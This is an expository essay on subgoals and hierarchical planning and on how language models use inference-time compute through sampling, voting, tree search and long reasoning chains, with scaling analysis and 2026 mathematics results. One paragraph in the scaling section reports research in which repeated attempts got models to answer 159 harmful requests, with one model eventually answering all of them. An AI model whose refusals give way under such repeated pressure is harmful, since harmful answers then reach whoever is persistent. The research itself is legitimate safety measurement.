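A subgoal is an intermediate state that splits one long search into shorter ones. Someone planning a trip abroad can work out how to get to the airport without also considering every street at the destination. Suppose a program has k evenly spaced subgoals on the way to a goal d steps away, counting the goal itself as the last. It can search for each in turn, which reduces the number of nodes searched from b^d to about k·b^(d/k). With b = 2, d = 100 and ten subgoals, that is 10,240 nodes instead of about 10^30.

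| Subgoals in a 100-step plan | Steps between them | Nodes, b = 2 | Nodes, b = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the goal only) | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^154 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^77 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.2 million | 3.8 × 10^31 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 | 2.8 × 10^16 |
| 20 | 5 | 640 | 1.1 billion |
| 50 | 2 | 200 | 61,250 |

The distance between subgoals matters more than their number. If b is 2 and there is a subgoal every ten steps, a 1,000-step plan requires searching 102,400 nodes, only ten times as many as a 100-step plan. But if the 1,000-step plan still has only ten subgoals, they are 100 steps apart and the search requires about 10^31 nodes. The number of nodes grows linearly with the length of the plan when the distance between subgoals is fixed, but exponentially when the number of subgoals is fixed.

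Richard Korf analysed these savings in a 1987 paper, *Planning as Search*, and identified the distance between subgoals as a basic measure of a problem's difficulty. He also studied *macro-operators*, stored sequences of actions that a program can use as a single step, which use extra memory to save time. He concluded that a hierarchy of abstractions can reduce the amount of search from exponential to linear.

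In such a hierarchy, the planner first solves a simplified problem that ignores most details, then uses the steps of that solution as subgoals for a more detailed plan. Suppose b is 2 and the finished plan has 81 steps. The planner finds a three-step outline, expands each step into three more detailed ones, and repeats the expansion twice. It solves 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 small problems, each three steps deep, which takes 40 × 2³ = 320 expansions. A direct search would take about 2 × 10^24. This calculation follows a model from Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. The model assumes that the planner can solve every small problem without disturbing its solutions to the others.

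### Where subgoals come from

In a *hierarchical task network*, people write the decompositions themselves. They might specify that delivering a package means driving to it, loading it, driving to its destination and unloading it, and that driving means following a sequence of roads. The planner then searches only among the decompositions it is given. This can be very fast, but someone has to write the decompositions, and the planner can't find a plan that they don't cover.

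In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a small policy with rules for where it can start and when it stops, such as "walk to the nearest door". A planner can treat the whole walk as one action, which makes the search shallower, but adding options also makes the search wider. If a robot has four basic moves and six options, b rises from 4 to 10. When four options can replace 40 moves, the search shrinks from 4^40 possibilities, about 10^24, to 10,000. But if none of the options is useful, the robot still needs 40 moves, and the search grows to 10^40 possibilities. Researchers often look for options that lead to bottlenecks, such as doorways, because many different plans pass through them.

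A *landmark* is a condition that every successful plan must make true at some point. For example, to enter a locked room, you must first have the key. Planners can find many landmarks from the problem description before they start searching. They can then use the landmarks as subgoals, or use the number remaining to estimate the distance to the goal. LAMA, the planner that competed with Levin tree search on Sokoban, uses such a count.

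### Problem width

Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, yet planners solve most standard benchmarks in seconds. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* offers an explanation based on a simple search called IW. As in Bylander's planning language, a state is a list of conditions that are true or false. IW(1) examines states in order of their distance from the start, but discards any state that doesn't make some condition true for the first time in the search. IW(2) also keeps states that make a pair of conditions true together for the first time, and IW(k) extends this to combinations of up to k conditions.

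With N conditions, IW(k) expands at most N^k states. If N is 1,000, IW(1) expands at most 1,000 states and IW(2) at most a million, while the problem could have as many as 2^1000 states, or about 10^301.

The *width* of a problem is the smallest k for which some set of combinations of at most k conditions meets two requirements. One of the combinations must hold at the start, and any shortest plan for one of them must either solve the whole problem optimally or become a shortest plan for another when one action is added. IW(k) finds a shortest plan for any problem of width k or less.

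Clearing a block at the bottom of a tower has width 1. The planner picks up the top block, puts it on the table, picks up the next one and so on, and each step makes one new condition true. Putting that block on top of a block from another tower has width 2, because the planner must keep the first block clear while it unstacks the second tower. Bonet and Geffner (2023) note in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* that block-stacking problems in general have no upper limit on width, because the goal can specify the positions of any number of blocks at once.

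Lipovetzky and Geffner took problems from 37 benchmark domains and split each problem with several goals into single-goal problems, 37,921 in all. In the average domain, IW(1) solved 37.0% of them, another 51.3% needed IW(2), and only 11.7% needed more. Running IW(1), IW(2) and so on in turn solved 34,627 problems within two hours and two gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762, and a search guided by a standard heuristic solved 34,849. IW did almost as well as the guided search even though it uses the goal only to check whether it has been reached.

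This suggests that these benchmarks are hard mostly because several goals have to be achieved together. The natural remedy is to achieve them one at a time. Lipovetzky and Geffner's program SIW does this by using IW to find a state that satisfies one more goal than before, then starting again from that state. SIW solved 27 of 30 elevator-scheduling problems, while the guided search solved 16. Both programs solved all 50 block-stacking problems, but SIW's plans averaged 48 steps, compared with 123 for the guided search.

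Bonet and Geffner explain why width is often small. Every problem in a domain has small width if one general strategy solves them all optimally and a planner can follow it by tracking only a few conditions at a time. They also describe *sketches*, short sets of rules that define what progress counts as the next subgoal. If every subproblem has small width and achieving the subgoals greedily leads to the goal, a planner can solve the whole problem in polynomial time. A policy that always gives the right action is the extreme case, with subgoals one step apart.

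Programs can also learn to choose subgoals from the states that a width-based search finds. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) reports learned policies of this kind that beat the planner LAMA by a wide margin. The lookahead takes time proportional to the number of objects, and the program runs it only a bounded number of times. Some hard planetary rover problems remain unsolved.

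Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems of width 1 from problems whose width is proportional to the number of conditions, even given the only shortest plan. There is therefore probably no quick general test for whether a new planning problem has low width. A planner doesn't need to know the width in advance, though, because it can try IW(1), then IW(2), and so on. Large width also doesn't always make a goal hard to reach. In Nguyen's construction, every reachable state lies on a route to the goal at most one action longer than the shortest, so only finding the shortest plan can be difficult.

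### Restarting the search at promising states

Most of these methods choose a subgoal and then commit to it. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) presents a search that uses signs of progress, called *clues*, without committing to any of them. A clue might be a box reaching its target in Sokoban or a useful lemma in a mathematical proof. The search can recognise a clue only on reaching it, and some clues are misleading.

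Their first example is a binary tree of depth 100 with a single solution among the leaves. There are 1,000 clues at random places at depth 50, and the solution lies below one of them. Without clues, an exhaustive search might have to examine all 2^100 leaves. A program that uses the clues can find all 1,000 and then search below each, which takes at most about 1,001 × 2^51 visits, or 2 × 10^18. That is more than 500 billion times fewer than 2^100, but at a million nodes per second it would still take some 70,000 years, because the program has to search 50 levels to reach the clues and another 50 below each one. Levin tree search, which ranks paths by d/π, makes almost no use of the clues and needs at least 2^99 visits.

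The new algorithm, root-LTS, in effect starts a separate Levin tree search at every state it visits. A function called a *rerooter* gives each state a weight, and root-LTS divides its effort among the searches in proportion to the weights of their starting states. It does this with a single queue. For each search that started above a state, root-LTS divides the cost of reaching the state from that search's starting point by the starting point's weight. The lowest result is the state's score, and root-LTS always expands the state with the lowest score.

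Suppose each step offers two equally likely actions, and a clue at depth 50 has the same weight as the start. A state ten steps below the clue has a search cost of about 2 × 10^18 measured from the start, but only 2,046 measured from the clue. Root-LTS will therefore examine the area below the clue long before it finishes searching the rest of the tree to the same depth. If that area contains no solution, the other searches continue.

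If a solution has three stages that each take 1,000 visits, Levin tree search may need 1,000³, or a billion, because the stages' visits multiply. Root-LTS avoids this multiplication. Its bound is the number of visits the hardest stage takes, multiplied by the total weight of all the states visited and divided by the weight of the state where that stage began. If only the three stages' starting points have weight, and their weights are equal, the bound is about 3,000 visits. In the best case, q restart points reduce a search that would take time T to one that takes on the order of q·T^(1/q). With T = 2^100 and ten restart points, this gives 10 × 2^10, or 10,240, as in the opening example.

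Misleading clues reduce this saving. Suppose each clue is at most *a* steps below the previous one and the solution is at most *a* steps below some clue. With q clues in total, including the start, root-LTS needs at most about q·2^(a+1) visits. For ten clues, all on the right path and ten steps apart, this bound is about 20,000 visits. Adding 990 misleading clues raises it to about two million.

No algorithm can do much better than root-LTS. Orseau and colleagues prove that when the solution is equally likely to be anywhere within *a* steps below any of *q* clues, every algorithm needs at least (*q*+1)·2^(*a*−1) visits on average. For 1,000 clues and *a* = 10, that is about 512,500 visits, a quarter of root-LTS's upper limit. The bound holds even if the algorithm is given the locations of all the clues in advance, because it still has to find which one leads to the solution.

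A poor rerooter can slow the search only by a limited amount. If each new clue gets a weight of one divided by the number of clues found so far, root-LTS is worse than the Levin tree search bound by at most a logarithmic factor, which is about 15 for a million clues.

Orseau and colleagues also worked through a Sokoban level with four boxes and a 25-move solution. The bound for Levin tree search with a simple policy was about 196 million visits. They treated pushing a box onto a target as a clue and gave less weight to later clues of the same kind. Root-LTS then solved the level in 1,853 visits. They designed the level to show the method at its best, so the result isn't evidence about typical puzzles.

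### Learning where to restart

In 2026, Tuero and colleagues tested three ways for a program to produce the weights itself. One groups the states found so far into clusters with many connections inside and few between them. A state's weight is one divided by the approximate size of its cluster, so the search concentrates on regions it has just entered, such as a new room. Another bases the weight on a learned estimate of the distance to the goal. With the settings they used, a state with a tenth of the original distance left gets about 55 times the weight of a state with half left.

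The third method adds the two weights together, which can be much better than using either alone. For example, if a solution is at depth 30 in a binary tree, and one method marks a restart point at depth 10 and the other at depth 20, each alone reduces the bound from about two billion visits to four million. Together they split the path into three equal parts and reduce the bound to about 8,000.

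Tuero and colleagues used four domains: BoulderDash, Sokoban, a route-planning puzzle, and CraftWorld. In CraftWorld, the player gathers materials and turns them into tools, and using up a material on the wrong item can make the goal unreachable. All the programs had to learn from scratch by solving training problems. The table compares Levin tree search without restarts, a version that uses a neural network to generate explicit subgoals, and root-LTS with the combined weights. The version that generates subgoals also uses a learned heuristic.

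| Domain | Training, no restarts | Training, generated subgoals | Training, learned restarts | Test, no restarts | Test, generated subgoals | Test, learned restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | unfinished | 94 million | 28 million | 195,451 | 360 | 93 |
| CraftWorld | unfinished | 252 million | 156 million | 306,224 | 1,413 | 1,348 |
| Sokoban | 173 million | 127 million | 95 million | 1,914 | 1,631 | 1,736 |
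| Route planning | 1,654 million | 23 million | 13 million | 217 | 46 | 56 |

The training columns give total expansions, and the test columns give expansions per solved problem. "Unfinished" means the program reached the limit of a million seconds. In BoulderDash, the version without restarts had by then solved only 106 of 10,000 training problems, which largely explains its poor test results. Restarts helped the program solve enough problems to begin learning, but they made little difference once a program had a good policy, as in Sokoban.

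Generating explicit subgoals also became harder as the levels filled with irrelevant detail. BoulderDash levels contain dirt, which disappears when the player walks through it and doesn't affect the task. With dirt in 10% of the cells, the generated-subgoal program needed 31 million expansions to train. At 20% it needed 300 million, and at 30% it ran out of time after solving 11 problems. Tuero and colleagues attribute this to the network using its capacity to reproduce the dirt in the future states it generates, instead of the keys and diamonds. Learned restarts don't require generating a future state, and even with 50% dirt, the program with combined weights finished training in 97 million expansions.

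At 50% dirt, clustering alone solved only 605 of the 10,000 training problems. Clustering works best when narrow bottlenecks separate the regions of a problem, because entering a new region is then a real sign of progress. The average number of connections across each cluster's boundary rose from 7.6 at 10% dirt to 16.6 at 50%. It was also 16.6 in Sokoban and 35.3 in the route-planning puzzle. In both, clustering alone needed about 50% more expansions on the test problems than the combined weights.

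### When subgoals interfere

Achieving one subgoal can undo another. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B are on the table, and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C, and it needs five moves in all. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up underneath both blocks. The best plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. A planner that completes either subgoal without taking the other into account has to make extra moves.

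Here the interference adds only two moves, but in other problems it can make the goal unreachable. In the benchmark domain Floortile, robots paint a floor and can't drive over tiles they have already painted. Every problem with a single tile to paint had an effective width of 1 or 2. Yet SIW, which completes one goal at a time, solved none of the 20 full problems. It runs a quick check that it won't have to undo the goals it has achieved, but it can still commit to a state from which the remaining goals are impossible.

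Some problems can't be solved by completing subgoals and leaving them alone. Korf (1985) pointed out that every known method for solving the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube temporarily breaks up parts that are already solved. Macro-operators, which are sequences of moves treated as single steps, provide a way around this. One can disturb the finished corners, put a new one in place and restore the others by the end, so a program that uses it doesn't have to plan through the intermediate states.

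If subgoals interact so strongly that the planner has to solve several gaps together, the exponents add. With b = 2, solving two ten-step gaps separately takes 2,048 expansions, but solving them jointly takes about a million. If all ten gaps in a 100-step plan interact this way, the search is back to 2^100 expansions.

### Outlines that can't be carried out

A planner that works from an outline may find that it can't fill in the details. A travel plan that ignores visas can look perfect until the traveller tries to book it. The planner then has to go back and find another outline.

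Bacchus and Yang modelled this with a fixed probability, p, that a planner can refine a given plan to the next level of detail. Each plan has B possible refinements. If p is 1, the planner never has to backtrack between levels, and the amount of search is linear in the length of the plan. If p is below 1/B, the amount of search is also roughly linear, because bad outlines fail almost at once. Between these values, the planner can spend a long time on outlines that fail late, and the amount of search rises by a factor on the order of (pB)^(n−1), where n is the number of levels. In the 81-step example with four levels, if each plan has 18 possible refinements and half of all plans can be refined, that factor is 9³, or 729.

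This takes a lot of computation, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the plan. As long as each gap stays three steps long, tripling the plan's length adds only one level, so the computation in this example grows roughly as the cube of the length. In experiments, Bacchus and Yang found that hierarchies reduced search only when the planner could refine most of its abstract plans, and that other hierarchies sometimes slowed planning. Their model also implies that the planner should usually settle the details most likely to cause failure first.

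Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, developed a program called ALPINE that builds hierarchies from the description of a problem. If a robot has to move boxes between rooms, ALPINE can leave the doors for later, because the robot can open them as it goes, but it can't do this with a door that the goal requires to be closed. ALPINE took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds per problem on the computers of the time, and its hierarchies significantly reduced search in several domains. It guarantees that filling in details won't undo what the outline achieved, but not that the details can be filled in.

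### The loss of optimality

Plans built from subgoals are often longer than necessary, because the shortest plan may not pass through any of them. In CraftWorld, the plans from root-LTS with combined weights were about 10% longer than those from weighted A*, and with clustering alone they were 50% longer.

That may be a small sacrifice, but a planner that must guarantee a near-shortest plan can lose the entire benefit. Orseau and colleagues describe a binary tree in which a chain of ten clues, ten steps apart, leads to a solution at depth 100. Another solution lies at depth 90, with no clues to its location. Root-LTS finds the first solution in on the order of 10,000 visits. Any algorithm that guarantees a plan within 10% of the shortest has to find the solution at depth 90, which takes about 10^27 visits on average.

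Abstraction can also fail to help when the planner uses it only to calculate estimates for A*. Valtorta (2018) shows that searching a hierarchy of simplified problems to get these estimates doesn't by itself reduce the total work of finding a shortest plan. The search for estimates can take as much effort as it saves.

### When the exponential returns

Hierarchy removes exponential growth in search only if the distance between subgoals stays bounded as plans get longer, which requires longer problems to have more levels of structure. Bacchus and Yang give the Towers of Hanoi as an example, since each disk can have its own level. In block stacking, the number of levels usually stays fixed, so the gaps between subgoals widen as the plan grows. A two-level hierarchy breaks a 10,000-step plan into 100-step gaps, and with a branching factor of 2, each gap takes about 10^30 expansions to search.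 *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* describes the assumptions behind the reduction from exponential to linear search time as difficult to guarantee in general.

Someone also has to find the subgoals. ALPINE can do this in seconds because it has an exact description of every action, and Tuero and colleagues' programs could practise on thousands of similar puzzles. Finding macros for a Rubik's Cube takes a search, but the player only has to do it once because the macros work for every scramble. A project unlike any previous one may have neither exact rules nor practice problems, and finding good subgoals could then be as hard as solving the original problem.

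Finally, the planner has to recognise a subgoal when it reaches one. If it knows that a good halfway point exists but can't tell it apart from the other states at that depth, it has to continue from all b^(d/2) of them. Searching another d/2 steps from each brings the total back to b^d. Kearns and colleagues' tree with one rewarded leaf is difficult for this reason.

Imperfect recognition of subgoals can also make the search cost exponential again, because false subgoals may lead to further false ones. If every state that looks like a subgoal leads to two more that look equally good, a plan with ten subgoals has about 2,000 candidates to search from, and a plan with 100 subgoals has about 10^30. To avoid this, the planner needs tests that reject most false subgoals soon after it reaches them. A programmer can often check within minutes that a component works before building on it. But a drug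 developer may have a compound that passes every laboratory and animal test, and learn only years later, in a large clinical trial, that it doesn't help patients.

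## Inference-time compute in language models

A language model can use extra computation on a hard problem by writing many separate answers, voting among them, searching a tree of partial answers, or writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Each method explores more possibilities than a single quick answer. The benefit depends largely on how reliably the system can recognise a good possibility, which also limited how much subgoals could help.

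### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest method is to give the model the same problem k times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ. A procedure called a *verifier* then checks whether each answer is correct, and the system returns one that passes. For software, the verifier can be a set of tests. For mathematics, it can be Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

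If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts, k | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

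If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, or 29 when p is 0.1, 299 when it is 0.01 and nearly 30,000 when it is 0.0001.

As with learned policies, p falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, it needs about 113,000 attempts at the whole sequence for a 95% chance that at least one gets every step right. But if the verifier can check each step separately, the system can retry each step until it passes, and completing all 100 takes about 111 single-step tries on average. This makes each step a recognisable subgoal, as described in the previous section.

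*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, contains the best-known early measurements. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, with tests serving as the verifier. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

Without a verifier, extra attempts don't help by themselves, because an answer picked at random is correct with probability p however many there are. An unreliable verifier can be nearly as bad. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Then 92% of the answers it accepts are correct when p is 0.1, 50% when p is 0.01, and 1% when p is 0.0001. Further attempts don't change these percentages. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct at p = 0.0001, the verifier could accept only about one in 90,000 wrong answers. So if p falls exponentially with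 the length of a plan, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts has to fall exponentially too to keep its accepted answers equally reliable.

Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 models given 10,000 attempts at each math problem produced a correct final answer at least once on over 95% of the problems. But methods that had to pick an answer without knowing the solution, by voting or by using a trained scoring model, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

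### Voting

A system can vote by sampling many chains of reasoning and returning the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Voting over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting turns a modest advantage into near certainty. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. When many answers are possible, the right one only needs to be more common than any single wrong one, so a success rate of 20% can be enough if the mistakes are scattered. As the number of votes grows, accuracy levels off at the share of problems where the model's most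 common answer is correct.

This makes voting useless for finding a rare insight. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. The million-step Hanoi system could use voting because each answer was a single move, but two sound plans for a six-month project will hardly ever be the same.

### Searching over partial answers

In a tree search, the model proposes several possible next steps, and a scoring function, often the same model with a different prompt, rates each partial answer. The system keeps only the best few and asks for further steps until it has complete answers. If it keeps four partial answers and gets four proposals for each, a 20-step answer takes about 320 proposals. Keeping every proposal would lead to about 10^12 complete answers.

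The amount of computation now grows linearly with the number of steps, but the system may drop the right path. If the scoring function keeps a correct partial answer 95% of the time at each step, the chance that one survives is 36% over 20 steps and 0.6% over 100 steps.

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Yao, Yu and colleagues, popularised tree search for language models with a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of reasoning and 74% with a tree search. These puzzles suit tree search unusually well because they take only three steps and it is often easy to see when the remaining numbers can't make 24.

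Snell, Lee and colleagues compared tree search with whole-answer sampling in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). They trained a verifier to score each step of a mathematical solution. Searching step by step did better than sampling whole answers when compute was limited, but often did worse with more compute, especially on easy problems, because the search found steps that the verifier overrated. By choosing the method based on each problem's difficulty, they matched ordinary sampling with about a quarter of the compute. Extra inference-time compute also let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, using the compute for a larger model worked better.

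The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a language model as AlphaZero was trained, using MCTS to produce better answers for the model to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model R1, lists this among the team's unsuccessful attempts. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so the researchers capped the number of continuations at each node, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train the value function, which guided every step of the search, to judge unfinished reasoning. They thought MCTS could still improve a model's answers if the value function was already good, but they couldn't get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model.

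### Long chains of reasoning

R1 instead learned to write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Writing helps partly because a language model, like the chess networks described earlier, does a fixed amount of computation in each pass through its layers, and each pass adds one token to the text. Suppose someone describes 1,000 swaps of five cups to a model with 100 layers and asks where a ball ends up. The model has too few layers to follow the swaps one at a time in a single pass. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, each pass has to handle only one swap.

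In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that, under standard assumptions, a transformer can solve only problems that split into parts a computer can handle in parallel if it is limited to a single pass. With a polynomial number of written steps, it can in principle solve any problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who compares thinking out loud to having something like memory. But in an exponential search, a model that has to examine 2^d possibilities one at a time still has to write on the order of 2^d steps.

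Developers train models to reason at length by reinforcement learning:

1. They collect problems whose final answers a program can check.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem.
3. The program marks each final answer right or wrong.
4. Training makes the attempts that scored above average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely.
5. The adjusted model makes new attempts.

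A model can learn to reason without being shown how. In DeepSeek's experiments, the chains grew longer during training, and the model began to check its work and go back to try other approaches. A single chain can therefore contain a search, in which one network proposes steps, evaluates them and abandons some. Training also amortizes search, as it does in board games, because what the model finds in its training attempts changes what it tries first later. During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's first such model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Taking a vote among its answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

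OpenAI had already announced o1, the first widely used model of this type, in September 2024. It scored 74% on the same competition with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI also published graphs in which accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, both in training and at inference. That December, o1's successor, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase.

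Developers have since made these runs much longer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, an OpenAI researcher says that o1 thought for seconds, while the model that took the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad thought for hours. In September 2026, many agents working together produced OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

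Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models write more on harder problems, so long answers would contain more mistakes than short ones even if length did no harm. A fair test therefore has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same problems, as Gema and colleagues did in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). They found tasks where accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one task, the question says that someone has an apple and an orange, gives an irrelevant probability about the variety of the apple, and asks how many fruits there are. Some models tried to use the probability when they reasoned for longer. An early mistake can also cause errors in later steps. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) cites several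 studies in which accuracy falls once the reasoning exceeds some length.

### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of compute

The straight lines in OpenAI's graphs look like what we would expect if the compute needed for search grows exponentially with depth. Suppose a problem d steps deep takes β^d units of compute, where β is the effective branching factor after the model's guidance. Each tenfold increase in compute then lets the model search a fixed number of steps deeper, as in exhaustive search. If a benchmark's problems are spread evenly over different depths, the model solves the same number of additional problems with each tenfold increase.

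However, the same line can appear without any search tree. Suppose p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies across problems, with as many problems between 0.1 and 1 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on down to one in a million. The formula for repeated attempts then gives an average success rate of 7% with one attempt, 21% with ten, 38% with 100, 54% with 1,000 and 71% with 10,000. Beyond ten attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 17 percentage points, whether the hard problems are hard because they need a fact the model rarely recalls, because their wording is confusing, or for some other reason.

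If each attempt has a small chance p of solving a problem, it takes about 22 times as many attempts to raise the chance of solving it at least once from 10% to 90%, so a single problem doesn't produce a straight line like this. When a benchmark score climbs steadily over four orders of magnitude of repeated sampling, most of the climb must come from differences in p between problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this with data from Brown and colleagues, in which small language models had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law. They proved that this happens when the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional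 to x^b, where b is a constant. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with p below about 1/k, so the unsolved share is proportional to k^−b. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share in half.

In another experiment, researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. For most models, the average success rate followed a power law as the number of attempts grew. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which eventually answered every request. Its average success rate rose faster than any power law allows because there was no group of extremely resistant requests to slow it down.

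So averaging explains the shape of the curve, at least for repeated sampling, but not why p varies so much. Deep search could be one reason. If a solution requires d correct choices and the model makes each with probability 1/β, then p is β^−d, and evenly spread values of d produce exactly the spread of p in the example above. Both explanations can be true, and we can't tell from a straight line how much each contributes.

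A better test is to make one kind of problem larger. Laber and colleagues did this with five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of open reasoning models, on four simple tasks such as adding a list of numbers. The success rate fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 26 numbers added. For the largest, with 70 billion, the same drop took about 364 numbers. If the decline continued at the same rate, repeated sampling with a perfect verifier would have an effective branching factor of about 1.04 with the small model and 1.003 with the large one.

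A simple procedure solves each of these tasks without search. The exponential decline in success looks more like the result of a small chance of error at every step. The length of correct answers grew only as a power of the problem's size, which supports this reading. Exponentially falling success, and the logarithmic returns that follow from it, are therefore not evidence that a model is searching an exponential tree. But the experiment doesn't show what happens on problems that do need search, and repeated errors make long plans just as difficult in practice.

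Extending the lines is also risky. A percentage can't pass 100, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that no single scaling exponent describes all tasks. Extra compute mostly repeats failures when the model is too weak, helps most at medium skill, and adds little once the model solves most problems. The table of attempts shows the same pattern. Going from one attempt to 100 adds 1 percentage point when p is 0.0001 and 62 points when p is 0.01, but it can't add more than 10 when p is 0.9. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) adds that training changes the returns to repeated attempts, so a curve measured on one model may not hold for its successor. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) found that formulas allowing the slope to change predicted larger-scale results best on 75% of the language tasks they tested.

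### OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. When it was written, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

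Exhaustive search can't explain these results. Suppose a proof depends on 50 decisions with ten plausible options each, which makes 10^50 combinations. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between one million and 20 million tokens. If a written proof takes 20,000 tokens, 20 million tokens is enough for 1,000 complete attempts. To succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, the model would have to choose correctly about 87% of the time at each decision, compared with 10% by chance. Real reasoning doesn't consist of independent attempts, but any reasonable figures lead to the same conclusion, that the model had extremely good guidance on the problems it solved.

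That guidance doesn't seem to have come from repeating familiar arguments. One of the results is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question had stayed open because nobody could define the integers within the fractions using the required kind of formula. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof avoids the need for that definition. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to approximate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found that it relied on a bizarre new recursive construction. A search that gave high probability only to standard moves would have been unlikely to reach that construction.

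The model also seems not to have needed an explicit tree search. OpenAI hasn't published the full October procedure, but it said that its earlier disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not from a system built to search through proof strategies.

The results reveal much less about how the compute needed grows with difficulty. They show how many of the 4,000 problems the model could solve with a budget of about three hours, but not how many more it could solve with 30 hours or 300. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same problems with several budgets and publish the failures too. The published average cost also covers only the successes. If the failed attempts took as much compute as the successful ones, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, each result required about eleven times that average. An earlier release left out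 even the number of attempts. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI spent under $2,000 on each of ten results, but that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had failed to solve at that price.

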